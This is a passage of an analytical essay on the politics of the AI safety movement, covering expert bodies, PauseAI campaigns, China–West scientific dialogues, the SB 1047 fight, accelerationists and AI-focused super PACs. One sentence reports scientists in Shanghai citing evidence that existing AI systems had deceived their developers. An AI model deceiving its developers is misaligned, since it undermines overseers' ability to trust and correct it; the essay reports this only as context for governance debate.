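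The closest model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, but governments approve that panel's summaries for policymakers line by line, whereas Bengio's writers had the final say over their text. This gave them more freedom but probably made the findings easier for a new government to disregard, since no minister had endorsed them. The writers made no policy recommendations. They also covered bias, privacy and jobs, so the report represents much more than the AI safety field.

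Haas argued that when experts are divided, the decision is left to politicians. The International AI Safety Report handles this problem cleverly by describing the disagreement accurately enough that all its writers could sign the description. The 2025 edition reports a broad consensus that the AI systems of the time could not escape human control. On the next several years, it says that some experts thought a loss of control implausible, some thought it likely, and others thought it fairly unlikely but serious enough to deserve attention. This wording prevents officials from claiming that scientists have dismissed the danger, but it does not help them decide how much to spend on preventing it.

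Some critics thought the first edition too narrow. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), a response published within about a week, argues that the edition's framing of safety frustrates meaningful debate and policy. It proposes system safety instead, an engineering tradition that looks for danger in how people, organisations and machines work together as well as in the machine. Researchers who share Bengio's concerns now concede part of this. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a summary of what AI researchers from many countries agree on, accepts that better tools for managing risk do little by themselves to improve governance. It also says that researchers had predicted some of the past year's prominent incidents and had known for years how to mitigate them, but market incentives were not enough to prevent them. If so, officials and companies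 already had the knowledge and did not act on it, which Haas's theory cannot easily explain.

The International AI Safety Report's influence on governments is hard to trace. The first edition was meant to inform the Paris summit of February 2025, where JD Vance dismissed "hand-wringing about safety." The report may have influenced officials less visibly, by giving them a common vocabulary and a respectable document to cite, but it is difficult to name a law that exists because of it.

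In October 2024, Bengio became chair of a working group on the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which tells companies how to comply with the EU's AI Act (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026). This is the last step in Haas's theory, where experts take up positions inside institutions. An expert who helps to draft a code has much more say over what companies must do than one who summarises the evidence.

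### Are they experts or advocates?

One criticism of AI safety's expertise is that much of the debate bypasses peer review. Bareis and colleagues therefore looked only at the peer-reviewed part. They searched two large academic databases in September 2024, found 188 articles on AI and existential risk after removing duplicates, and kept 81. At least two of the three reviewers read each one. They report finding bold and often unsupported claims, as well as some papers that define dangerous AI by consciousness or sentience, which nobody knows how to measure.

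The result damages those papers more than it does the field's technical researchers. The search terms were phrases such as "human extinction" and "catastrophic risk", so a study of how to detect deception in a language model would not appear unless it used them. Much of the field's best work comes out at conferences or as preprints. Bareis and colleagues are also unreliable on the politics. They list Vance and the investor Marc Andreessen among the people who helped put existential risk at the centre of American policymaking, though Vance's Paris speech did the opposite and Andreessen is one of the field's best-known opponents.

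Evidence from inside the field is more worrying. Keivan Navaie checked 10 alignment papers for *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*. Nine discussed their limitations seriously and four reported worst-case or adversarial results, but none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. Navaie coded the papers alone and describes the work as a pilot. With so few papers, the true share with independent checks could be as high as 28%. He also had no comparison group, so ordinary machine-learning papers might do no better. Even so, a field that warns of irreversible disasters has more reason than most to seek independent checks of its work.

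Whether this disqualifies AI safety as an epistemic community depends on whose definition one uses. Ernst Haas, who brought the concept into international relations, described such communities as believing in tests of reality that outsiders could share. In 1992, his son Peter required only that the group have its own internal tests. According to Cross, Peter Haas later argued that experts needed peer-reviewed publications to validate their knowledge. Cross disagreed because diplomats and generals influence policy as experts without publishing in journals. By her standard, a forum with strict norms could be enough.

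Insularity is a more serious charge because it bears on Haas's test of honesty, which is whether experts withdraw when the evidence goes against them. Haas wrote that close ties give members moral support for unpopular beliefs and discourage them from recanting them. Ties within AI safety are very close, and decisive evidence against its central claim is hard to find because the claim is about systems that don't yet exist. Since the pause letter, companies have trained many models more powerful than GPT-4 without a catastrophe, and few signatories have recanted. They can reasonably reply that the letter described a risk, not a certainty, and that the July 2026 attack confirmed part of what they feared. But a community that counts an incident as confirmation should also be able to say what it would count as evidence against its claim.

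The final charge is that the field presents advocacy as expertise. Bareis and colleagues say that the Center for AI Safety helped draft SB 1047. Critics of Haas's theory, such as James Sebenius and Claire Dunlop, have argued that expert communities always end up bargaining and building coalitions like everyone else. But Haas's definition includes a policy aim, so wanting a law does not make someone a false expert. Cross requires that the aim follow from the knowledge. A researcher who recommends tests because she has seen models behave dangerously meets this condition, while one who settled on a moratorium and then looked for evidence does not. Legislators will struggle to tell the two apart.

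### Who pays for recognised expertise

Under this theory, experts can change what governments want, so it gives more support than most theories do to the claim that ideas matter. That support is weaker than it seems, because officials who cannot judge an argument have to judge the person making it. They rely on prizes, posts and institutions, all of which cost money.

The credentials that give AI safety experts influence have been funded by several sources. Hinton and Bengio made their reputations in neural networks, mostly in universities, before AI safety had donors, so Open Philanthropy's money explains little about why presidents and prime ministers listen to them. It explains much more about the influence of policy analysts, since the foundation funded the Center for Security and Emerging Technology and AI work at RAND, whose names give analysts access to policymakers in Washington.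 Since 2023 governments have also funded expertise, through Britain's AI Safety Institute and the International AI Safety Report.

The nuclear case suggests that funding experts does not determine their advice. The American armed forces funded much of the strategists' and physicists' work, yet some of these experts concluded that a defence the armed forces wanted would make war more likely. In AI safety, donor-funded analysts, government scientists and Bengio have all favoured testing advanced models, which is evidence against the idea that donors dictate what experts say. However, these groups are not fully separate, since Paul Christiano advised Open Philanthropy years before he joined the American safety institute.

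Donors can choose which kinds of expert are available to advise officials. In 2023, a government seeking advice could find many people who had thought about testing AI models for biological weapons risks, but far fewer who had studied how a pause in AI development might work in practice. Donors probably funded the work they considered useful, but their choices narrowed the advice officials heard.

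AI companies may now be the most important funders of AI expertise. Transformer notes that a university could have afforded the work that led to GPT, which OpenAI did in 2018, because training a language model then took only a handful of graphics processors. The people who know the newest models best now tend to work for the companies that sell them. Under the White House accord, the companies will also hire their own auditors.

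## Advocacy across borders

Campaigners whose own government ignores them can look for help abroad. *Activists beyond Borders* (1998), by the American political scientists Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink, explains how this happens, drawing mainly on campaigns over human rights, the environment and violence against women. Keck and Sikkink use the term "transnational advocacy network" for the activists, experts, journalists, foundation staff and officials in several countries who share values and a vocabulary and constantly exchange information.

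Haas defines epistemic communities by their members' expertise and shared beliefs about cause and effect. Keck and Sikkink define advocacy networks by a shared conviction about what is right, so a prisoner's mother can belong as easily as a professor. In AI safety, the scientists around Bengio fit Haas's definition better, and PauseAI's volunteers fit Keck and Sikkink's.

### The boomerang

Keck and Sikkink's best-known idea is the boomerang. A group that can't influence its own government contacts allies in other countries, who persuade their governments or an international body to put pressure on the first government. E-International Relations' *From Transnational to Transcalar* describes the route as local to international and back to local. After the 1976 coup in Argentina, for example, families and human rights groups collected evidence about people the junta had abducted and passed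 it to organisations abroad. The United States cut military aid, and in 1979 the junta admitted investigators from the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights.

Because these networks have little power of their own, they rely on four tactics:

- information: getting reliable and usable facts, including witnesses' testimony, to the people who can act on them
- symbols: using events, stories or famous people to make a distant problem vivid
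- leverage: bringing in somebody stronger, such as a government that controls aid
- accountability: holding governments or companies to promises they have made in public

Keck and Sikkink thought the most promising campaigns concerned bodily harm to vulnerable people, with a short chain of events linking the harm to somebody responsible. The target also had to need something from outsiders, or at least care what they thought. Campaigners against extinction from AI have no victims to show. The American government is also a difficult target, because most other governments need more from it than it needs from them.

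### How the cause travelled

AI safety has spread to new countries by all three of the routes that Sidney Tarrow described in a 2005 book on activism across borders. People who trust one another pass a cause on, strangers pick it up from the media, or a broker connects groups that had no contact before.

From the start, personal ties formed through early mailing lists linked the San Francisco Bay Area and Oxford. The cause reached the Netherlands when Meindertsma, in Utrecht, read a book written in Oxford. PauseAI, the group he founded, then spread partly through personal contact. About 60 volunteers from around the world met in London in June 2025 for its first training conference. According to PauseAI UK, the German group then organised a petition that 150 professors signed, and the conference inspired one volunteer to initiate and fund the next one, in Brussels. The page for PauseAI's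 *PauseCon London 2026* shows 107 attendees.

Brokers were more important in Asia. The Safe AI Forum, which began as a project of the Berkeley research group FAR AI, organises meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation, hosted a safety forum at China's main AI conference in July 2025. Its English newsletter, including *Special Edition* (2025), explains Chinese developments to foreigners. Singapore's government is also a broker, and gathered over 100 experts from 11 countries in 2025, according to *Strengthening global AI Safety*. Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) lists people from Fudan University, Huawei and Japan's AI safety institute among those involved in its second exchange in May 2026.

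### Ten institutes

The institutes that governments set up around the time of the Bletchley summit formed an international network in November 2024. Its members are Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. In December 2025 they dropped "safety" from its name and renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* (2025) presents the change as a new focus on long-term priorities.

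UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the network's 2026 meeting in Seoul and its first guide for outside evaluators. The guide covers choosing benchmarks, making results comparable, and getting a model to reveal its full abilities during a test.

These institutes work for governments and do not campaign, so they are not an advocacy network. But people in AI safety had wanted governments to be able to test advanced models. The United States stayed in the institutes' network after Trump returned to office, so cooperation on methods seems to survive a change of government more easily than a shared commitment to safety does. China, the other leading developer of AI, is not a member.

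### Scientists from China and the West

Chinese and Western scientists have had to meet by other means, such as the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which began in October 2023. The dialogues resemble the Pugwash conferences, where Soviet and Western scientists discussed nuclear weapons during the Cold War. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) names four founders: Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, and Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua. Yao, like Bengio, has won the Turing Award. There have been five meetings, in Oxford, Beijing, Venice, Shanghai and London.

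The scientists who met in Beijing in 2024 proposed red lines, things that AI systems should never do. In Venice that September, the scientists turned to enforcing these limits, according to IT-Online. In July 2025, the Shanghai participants cited evidence that existing systems had deceived their developers and called on governments and researchers to keep advanced AI under human control, the Chinese news site Huanqiu (2025) reported.

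In 2026 the London participants concentrated on misuse. They asked governments to treat AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological weapons as a common threat, and predicted that within a year groups with very little technical skill would have some of the cyberattack capabilities of states. They mentioned loss of control as a future challenge. Misuse is an easier subject for diplomacy because no government wants terrorists to have such capabilities, and officials can agree on that without agreeing about superintelligence. But the timing may simply reflect events that spring, when Anthropic released Claude Mythos only to a limited group because of security concerns.

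It is hard to tell how much such meetings affect governments. *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) credits unofficial talks between the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua, begun in 2019, with helping to prepare an official meeting in Geneva in May 2024. But the article was an appeal for more talks between governments, and it takes little evidence to claim that one meeting helped to prepare another. American and Chinese leaders agreed in May 2026 to hold new talks on AI safety. According to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026), former officials defended those talks as a way for Washington to learn about China's advances and vulnerabilities. Concern for humanity in general, the scientists' main reason for meeting, played a much smaller part in that defence.

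### PauseAI in London and Brussels

PauseAI is now a federation whose international body gives new national chapters their initial funding and expects them to become separate legal entities that raise their own. The British group cost about £100,000 a year to run in early 2026, and until then the international body had paid for all of it.

PauseAI UK's August 2025 letter to Demis Hassabis, signed by 63 British politicians, is the field's clearest example of accountability politics. Google DeepMind had signed international commitments on testing its most advanced models, but did not let Britain's AI Security Institute examine Gemini 2.5 Pro before release. A couple of months after the letter, Google gave the institute early access to Gemini 3 Pro. PauseAI UK points out the sequence but stops short of claiming credit, which is wise, since Google may have planned to give access anyway. The campaigners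 had a specific promise, evidence that the company had broken it, and signatories it could not easily ignore.

On 23 February 2026, PauseAI held a conference inside the European Parliament in Brussels. Russell and a vice-president of the Parliament spoke, as did Brando Benifei, one of the main architects of the EU's AI Act. PauseAI's *EU parliamentarians acknowledge the catastrophic risks of artificial intelligence* puts the demonstration outside at about 100 people. The demonstrators wanted the EU to open negotiations on a global treaty to pause the development of the most advanced AI. Benifei suggested extending the AI Act's code of practice to systems that companies use internally, which would be useful but far short of a treaty.

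The London march followed five days later. Its organisers asked the heads of AI companies to publicly support a pause, as a first step towards binding international rules. PauseAI UK reported about 300 marchers, half of them its own supporters and half Pull the Plug's, and believed its protests were doubling in size roughly every seven months. A reader of its report objected that only about 150 of the marchers had come for a pause, and that the comparable figures for earlier protests were roughly 20, 20 and 40, which shows growth but not obviously exponential growth. If the trend had held from 300, the November march would have drawn a little over 700. The reported attendance of "hundreds" is consistent with either that figure or no growth.

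### Did it come back to Washington?

The boomerang would have worked only if American advocates who lost access to the White House in January 2025 had found allies in London, Brussels or the UN, and those allies had changed what the US government did. Neither step fits the record well.

American advocates mostly campaigned within the United States, and many turned to state governments. PauseAI US's *PauseCon US* invited volunteers to Washington in April 2026 to learn lobbying, meet their representatives and demonstrate outside the Capitol. The Future of Life Institute, an American organisation, lobbies in Brussels, but it began doing so before Trump returned to office.

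British allies could offer little help in putting pressure on Washington. In December 2025 PauseAI UK helped to organise a parliamentary debate on AI safety and drafted some of the speeches, but the British government had already joined the American one in refusing to sign the Paris summit declaration. The letter to Hassabis is the closest thing to a boomerang in this history, because it put pressure from Britain on an American company's subsidiary. But British campaigners started it, and they wanted to change a company's conduct, not American policy.

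The EU has more power over American companies because they want to sell there. In 2026, however, it postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems by 16 months. Trump had threatened tariffs against countries that regulate American technology firms, so the US was also putting pressure on the EU. European companies wanted the delay too, so the threat can't fully explain it.

The first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in July 2026, was open to all 193 UN member states. The United States sent working-level officials, and its speaker talked about AI adoption and economic growth. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues note in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) that the General Assembly has so far provided for only one more session.

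Washington did change its position, but for other reasons. On 2 June, a month before the Geneva meeting, Trump signed an order inviting companies to voluntarily give the government up to 30 days' access to new models before release. MacCarthy and Schonander, writing in early May, thought Claude Mythos had changed the administration's mind. American officials were reacting to what an American model could do, and there is no sign that a foreign government persuaded them.

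### Red lines and superintelligence

Two larger appeals appeared in the autumn of 2025. In September Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner, announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines in a speech at the UN. More than 200 prominent people asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on what AI must never do. In October the Future of Life Institute published its Statement on Superintelligence, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it would be safe and the public strongly supported it. Over 100,000 people eventually signed the statement.

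The red lines campaign and the superintelligence statement were both good symbolic politics. A Nobel laureate at the UN attracts attention, as does a petition signed by both Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, once Trump's strategist. Neither appeal had any leverage. Nor could they hold any government to account, because none had promised what they asked for. The red lines campaign had a forum and a deadline but left governments to decide what the lines should be. The superintelligence statement made a definite demand, but it had no forum or deadline and addressed no particular government.

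The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots had more of these advantages from the start. Activists launched it in 2013 to seek a ban on weapons that choose and kill targets by themselves. Later that year, the parties to the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed to discuss the subject. *Activism by the AI Community* describes campaign members talking to diplomats there, and a 2015 letter that 4,500 AI and robotics researchers signed. In 2020 Belfield thought the campaign's prospects resembled those of the campaigns against landmines and cluster munitions at a similar stage.

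| Campaign | Demand | Forum | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Killer robots, 2013 | A ban on autonomous weapons | A UN weapons convention, from the first year | The UN secretary-general still calling for controls in July |
| Red lines, 2025 | An agreement by the end of 2026, content left open | The UN in general | Next UN dialogue not until May 2027 |
| Superintelligence, 2025 | A conditional ban | None | A voluntary American accord that bans nothing |

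The killer robots campaign therefore suggests that a clear demand and a forum are not enough. Countries in the weapons convention decide by consensus, so one objector can stop a ban. The campaigns against landmines and cluster munitions got round this in 1997 and 2008 by helping willing governments to negotiate separate treaties. Those treaties were worth having even without the United States, Russia and China, because a country that gives up landmines lays fewer of them whatever its neighbours do. A ban on superintelligence without the United States and China would not cover the countries most likely to build it.

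Keck and Sikkink distinguished between putting an issue on the agenda, changing what governments say, changing their procedures and policies, and changing how they behave. The two appeals of 2025 have helped mostly with the agenda. Ressa and Bengio, who also signed the red lines call, now co-chair the UN's scientific panel on AI, whose 40 members come from all five UN regions. When they presented its first report in July, they declined to recommend policies because they thought this would politicise the evidence. The panel gave them a hearing from every government, but they could not use it to ask for red lines.

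In November 2026, OpenAI's leaders moved closer to the superintelligence statement's position by proposing limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. The Hugging Face attack gave them a more pressing reason to do so than the statement, a petition that was by then a year old.

### An export from two rich countries?

Critics can object that AI safety is an Anglo-American worry that its supporters have exported. *Inverting the Boomerang* (2017) describes a similar pattern, in which international organisations that face an obstacle in international politics start a campaign themselves and then recruit local partners. This raises the question of whose interests the campaign represents. PauseAI's seeding of chapters looks like this pattern, as does PauseAI Australia's campaign to keep safety on the agenda of the February 2026 summit in Delhi.

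The objection applies least to China. Yao and Zhang helped to found the dialogues, and two of the three hosts in Shanghai were Chinese institutes. China has had rules for generative AI since 2023, and MacCarthy and Schonander cite Chinese advisers' recent public assessment of the weaknesses in Chinese models. These are senior people with their own authority, and nobody in Berkeley could have sent them instructions. However, the Chinese side of the network consists of scientists and institutes that work with the state's approval. Premier Li Qiang opened the conference where Concordia AI held its forum. A Chinese PauseAI marching on a company's offices is hard to imagine, so the cause has reached China's experts but hardly its public.

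Evidence from the Global South gives the objection much more support. Kenya is the only African member of the network of institutes, which has no member from Latin America. DSIT's *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists the African Centre for Technology Studies and AI Safety Asia among its outside reviewers, but reviewing a text is a smaller role than deciding what goes into it. PauseAI UK says that London has more members than any other city. The group's proposed treaty would let any sufficiently large group of countries veto the release of a superhuman system, so that poorer countries could bargain for a share of the benefits. The proposal is generous to poorer countries, but Europeans seem to have drafted it.

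Governments also have priorities other than safety. In the more than 1,500 written submissions the UN received before its dialogue, governments were the only group to rank building up countries' own AI capacity first. Most other groups put safety first, which counts against the idea that only rich countries care about it, though Tanner and colleagues don't break the answers down by country, and organisations that write to the UN are hardly typical of the public. China has proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization that offers help with AI development, and twenty-nine countries have signed up.

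People in Kenya and India have organised against AI independently of PauseAI. Shaastra's *Pause before you leap* (2026) describes a Kenyan association that wants better conditions for workers who label data for AI systems, and Indian residents who oppose giant data centres in Mumbai and Visakhapatnam because they fear for their water and electricity. Anybody in Nairobi with an internet connection can read Yudkowsky, so access to the arguments doesn't explain why these groups' concerns differ from PauseAI's. Grants and friendships explain some of the difference, since both have been concentrated in the Bay Area and Britain. Another reason is that workers in Nairobi encountered AI as a badly paid job, and residents of Visakhapatnam encountered it as a data centre that would need their water, well before either had much reason to ask whether it might escape human control.

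## Organised opposition to AI safety

Investors, executives and White House officials campaign against AI safety, mostly in the United States and mostly since 2023. The Kenyan data workers and Indian residents who campaign over AI have complaints of their own, but they don't campaign against AI safety. In 1996, the sociologists David Meyer and Suzanne Staggenborg proposed a theory of how movements acquire organised opponents.

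### When a movement acquires opponents

Meyer and Staggenborg defined a countermovement as a network of people and organisations that shares a movement's subject of concern but makes competing demands on the state and competes with the movement for press and public attention. Simin Fadaee's chapter in Derichs and Fennert's *Women’s Movements and Countermovements* (2014) sets out their three conditions that make a countermovement likely to arise: the original movement shows signs of success, its goals threaten some group's interests, and its opponents have political allies who can help them organise. Opposition is more likely to last if its leaders can present the dispute as part of a larger conflict over values.

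Many opponents of a movement do not belong to a countermovement. A trade association that asks a legislator to delete a clause is lobbying, and would do so even if no movement existed. Other critics act alone and want different things. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, has for years ridiculed the fear that AI could cause human extinction. Deborah Raji objected to licences for AI companies because she wanted Congress to deal with present harms.

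Lobbies and countermovements often mix, however. *Environmental Countermovements* (Brulle and Aronczyk, 2019) describes American opposition to climate policy as a loosely coordinated collection of corporations, trade associations, foundations, think tanks and public relations firms. Some were protecting their market position, while others believed that environmental rules threatened economic liberty. Companies also recruited allies. In the 1970s the publicist E. Bruce Harrison assembled contractors, corporations and labour unions into a coalition against certain environmental controls. Company money therefore doesn't prove that opposition is merely a lobby, and a more useful test is whether anyone would carry on without it.

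### The accelerationists

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, began on Twitter in 2022, before ChatGPT's release. Its best-known founder was known as Beff Jezos until December 2023, when Forbes identified him as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google. Verdon and his friends argued from thermodynamics that life and markets tend to capture and use ever more energy, and that people should accelerate this process instead of letting a central authority steer it. The movement's name is a mocking reference to effective altruism. Supporters added "e/acc" to their usernames and called their opponents "decels" and "doomers".

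E/acc had no lobbyists and asked legislators for nothing. It also began before AI safety had met Meyer and Staggenborg's first condition, that the opposed movement show signs of success, at least in politics. In 2022 AI safety had won almost nothing from any government, but it had won jobs, money and prestige in Silicon Valley, and e/acc started as a revolt against that subculture. *Mouvement/contre-mouvement*, from AISLF, an association of French-speaking sociologists, reports a criticism that fits this case, that the theory is too mechanical in treating a second movement as a reaction produced by the first.

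Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, brought these ideas to a much larger audience with *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, published on 16 October 2023. He wrote that slowing AI would cause deaths that AI could have prevented, which he called "a form of murder". He blamed society's doubts about technology on a long demoralisation campaign, and listed existential risk, tech ethics and the precautionary principle among its slogans. The manifesto's list of "patron saints" included Beff Jezos.

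Andreessen's manifesto presented AI as part of a larger conflict over values, between growth and decline. He also answered Yudkowsky's warning that building superintelligence would kill everyone with the claim that failing to build AI already kills people, though neither man can identify specific victims.

Meyer and Staggenborg's conditions fit the organised opposition better than e/acc, because all three were in place by the summer of 2024. The AI safety movement had shown signs of success with Biden's executive order and the Bletchley summit, two weeks after the manifesto. Its proposals threatened venture capitalists, who own stakes in many small AI companies, and developers such as Meta that release their models for anyone to download. The opposition gained political allies last, in July 2024, when the Republicans promised in their platform to repeal Biden's order, and Andreessen and his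 partner Ben Horowitz announced that they were backing Donald Trump.

### The fight over SB 1047

California State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. In its final form, the bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10^26 computing operations, the threshold in Biden's order. Developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", meaning mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. They would also have had to write a safety plan, hire an outside auditor every year, report serious incidents within 72 hours, protect whistleblowers, and be able to shut down any model under their control. The state's attorney general could have sued developers who did not comply.

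The advocacy arm of the Center for AI Safety co-sponsored the bill with Encode and one other group. Hinton, Bengio and Russell supported it, as did the Hollywood actors' union, more than 100 current and former employees of AI companies and, at a late stage, Elon Musk. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz opposed it, as did the start-up investor Y Combinator, which organised a letter from start-up founders. Andrew Ng and Fei-Fei Li, both prominent AI researchers, argued against the bill. Representative Zoe Lofgren and seven other California Democrats in Congress signed a letter opposing it, and Nancy Pelosi issued a statement against it. Anthropic first asked for changes, got many of them, and then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

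The opponents' best argument concerned open models. A company can't control what strangers do with a model once it has been released for download, so companies that feared being sued might stop releasing models. That would hurt start-ups that depend on those models, even though the bill exempted the start-ups themselves. Wiener's amendments partly addressed this by excluding copies outside the developer's control from the shutdown rule and by shifting responsibility to anyone who spent more than $10 million modifying a model. Some opponents also claimed, misleadingly, that the bill could send developers to prison. An early version made it perjury to lie to the state about safety, but Wiener later removed that provision.

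Both chambers of California's legislature passed SB 1047 by wide margins, but Governor Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He wrote that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller models might be just as dangerous, and that the bill ignored whether a model was used in a risky setting. He also noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. His stated objection would justify a broader law, which the companies wanted even less, so many advocates concluded that he had given in to lobbying. That is plausible but hard to prove. He signed more than a dozen other AI bills that month, so he was not simply doing what the industry wanted, though none of those bills threatened it as much.

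The scale of the response to a single state bill fits a finding about climate politics. *Globalizing opposition to pro-environmental institutions* (Furuta and Bromley, 2025) tracked where organisations opposed to climate action appeared across more than 160 countries from 1990 to 2018. These organisations were more likely to appear in countries with more extensive environmental policies and institutions. Countries with larger oil revenues, emissions or industrial sectors were no more likely to have them, after accounting for other differences. Furuta and Bromley conclude that state action creates opponents by giving them a common threat and a target.

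The study records only whether a country had such an organisation, so it gives little information about where opposition is strong. An oil company can also fund a think tank in a country without oil. Still, the sequence in AI is similar. Bostrom's book drew bad reviews, and a California bill drew opposition from a coalition of companies, investors and members of Congress.

### From Sacramento to Congress

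Opponents of regulation would not have to defeat bills in every state legislature if a federal law pre-empted, or overrode, state laws. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed, by one vote, a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate's version tied the ban to federal money for broadband.

Supporters of the proposed federal ban on state AI rules said that 50 different sets of rules would cripple small companies and help China. Forty state attorneys general from both parties objected, as did 17 Republican governors, who thought the states were entitled to make their own rules. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, whose state protects musicians from AI imitations of their voices, negotiated a five-year version with the ban's main sponsor, Ted Cruz. She then abandoned the deal and proposed removing the ban, which the Senate did on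 1 July by 99 votes to 1.

AI safety groups had campaigned against the ban, but they were not mainly responsible for its defeat. Leicht notes that PauseAI played a much smaller part than the populist right under Steve Bannon. Republican leaders tried again that autumn but failed to attach pre-emption to the annual defence bill. Trump then issued his December order against state AI laws.

The pre-emption fight also weakened Andreessen's account of the conflict as one between people who believe in progress and people who fear it. In Congress, the fight split Republicans between those who wanted to help technology companies and those who distrusted them as much as Democrats did. The White House supported the opposition to AI safety, but the right was never united behind it.

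### Super PACs

Super PACs are campaign committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on American elections, provided they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, the largest one devoted to AI, started in August 2025, the month after the Senate vote. Its first backers included Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife, and Joe Lonsdale, who co-founded the software company Palantir. It copied Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that had spent over $130 million on the 2024 elections and deterred many candidates from criticising the industry.

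Two former members of Congress, the Republican Chris Stewart and the Democrat Brad Carson, responded that November with Public First, which backs candidates who favour AI safety rules. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to its advocacy arm.

| Network | What it wants | Money known by early 2026 | Main backers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | One light national rule in place of state laws | $125 million raised in 2025 | Andreessen Horowitz, the Brockmans |
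| Meta's committees | State politicians friendly to the AI industry | About $65 million planned | Meta |
| Public First | Safety rules, and no pre-emption without them | $20 million from Anthropic, with a target of at least $50 million | Anthropic and individual donors |

When these figures were reported, the industry's committees had several times as much money as their opponents. Most of the campaign was still to come, so final spending was probably higher.

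The early results were mixed. In March 2026 Public First's Democratic committee spent more than $1 million to help Representative Valerie Foushee of North Carolina, who narrowly survived a primary challenge from the left. In Illinois, Leading the Future backed two former members of Congress seeking to return. Melissa Bean won her Democratic primary, and Jesse Jackson Jr. lost his. Later in the year, Hashim and Irwin reported that Leading the Future was struggling while the committees favouring safety gained ground.

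The Democratic victories in November are weak evidence of which committees won, because both networks supported candidates from both parties. Win rates are also weak evidence, because committees tend to back likely winners, who might have won without their help. The exit poll that found voters were concerned about AI included data centres, which neither network had made its main subject. Doug Fiefia's primary victory in Utah, after the White House had opposed his AI bill, is stronger evidence, but it was only one state senate race.

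A better measure of Leading the Future's success would be the number of legislators it deterred from introducing a bill, but nobody can count them. Fairshake's reputation rests on the same kind of deterrence.

### Copying the other side

Fadaee, drawing on earlier theorists, observes that movements and countermovements often come to use similar terms, as when feminists and religious conservatives both claim to defend respect for women. The two sides of the AI debate have borrowed each other's methods as well as each other's words. Leading the Future has one affiliated committee for Democrats, Think Big, and one for Republicans, American Mission. Public First has the same arrangement, with Jobs and Democracy PAC for Democrats and Defending Our Values PAC for Republicans, and none of the four committees has AI in its name.

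In New York, the political committee Leading the Future opposed Alex Bores, a state legislator who had sponsored the state's AI safety law and was running for Congress. Some of its advertisements attacked him for having worked at Palantir, which supplies software to the immigration authorities, although Joe Lonsdale, one of the committee's backers, had co-founded the company. The committee evidently didn't expect Democratic voters to turn against a candidate for regulating AI.

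Opposition also changed what the movement asked for. After Newsom vetoed SB 1047, Wiener dropped liability and concentrated on transparency, and Newsom signed the resulting bill, SB 53. Advocates increasingly talk about American leadership and national security because their opponents do. Some supporters of a pause drew the opposite lesson. They had heard for years that moderate proposals would succeed where radical ones would fail, and then saw companies fight a moderate bill as hard as they could have fought a radical one. They argue that if compromise doesn't reduce opposition, the movement may as well ask for what it wants.

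The opponents softened their message too. By 2025 their public arguments had shifted from thermodynamics and the virtues of acceleration to small businesses and competition with China. They also called for a single national standard, which implies that some regulation is acceptable, though a standard with few requirements would still suit them well.

Meyer and Staggenborg also expected opposing movements to follow each other from one venue to another, particularly in federal countries, where the losing side can turn to a different level of government. Advocates who got nothing from Congress went to Sacramento. Their opponents defeated them there and then asked Congress to ban state AI laws. When the ban failed, the opponents turned to the president, the courts and the elections. The advocates responded by setting up election committees.

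### Charge and countercharge

In his June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, Andreessen accused the AI safety movement of aiding regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to control the rules meant to restrain it. He compared the movement to the supporters of the American ban on alcohol. Baptists supported the ban because they thought drinking was sinful, and bootleggers supported it because they sold illegal drink. In his analogy, the Baptists are people who sincerely fear AI, and the bootleggers are company heads who want licences that would keep competitors out. He added that some of the apparent Baptists were paid to be alarmed.

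David Sacks similarly accused Anthropic in October 2025 of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Critics cite Nirit Weiss-Blatt's tally of donors as evidence that the campaign behind the rules is a front. They argue that the donors fund fear about AI and that companies they have invested in profit from it.

Some facts support the charge. Sam Altman asked the Senate for a licensing agency in May 2023, when OpenAI was well ahead of its rivals. Moskovitz and Tallinn, two of AI safety's largest donors, both invested in Anthropic. Dan Hendrycks, whose organisation sponsored SB 1047, had co-founded Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for safety and might have gained customers from the bill's audits. He gave up his stake after critics pointed this out.

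The history of SB 1047 is evidence against this charge, however. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, even though it applied to them and exempted start-ups. If strict rules mainly protected the largest companies, these companies should have welcomed it. The charge fits Anthropic better, since it supports transparency rules that would oblige its competitors to do what it already does. But Anthropic also spent the summer of 2024 asking Wiener to weaken his bill, which is hard to reconcile with wanting regulation to keep competitors out.

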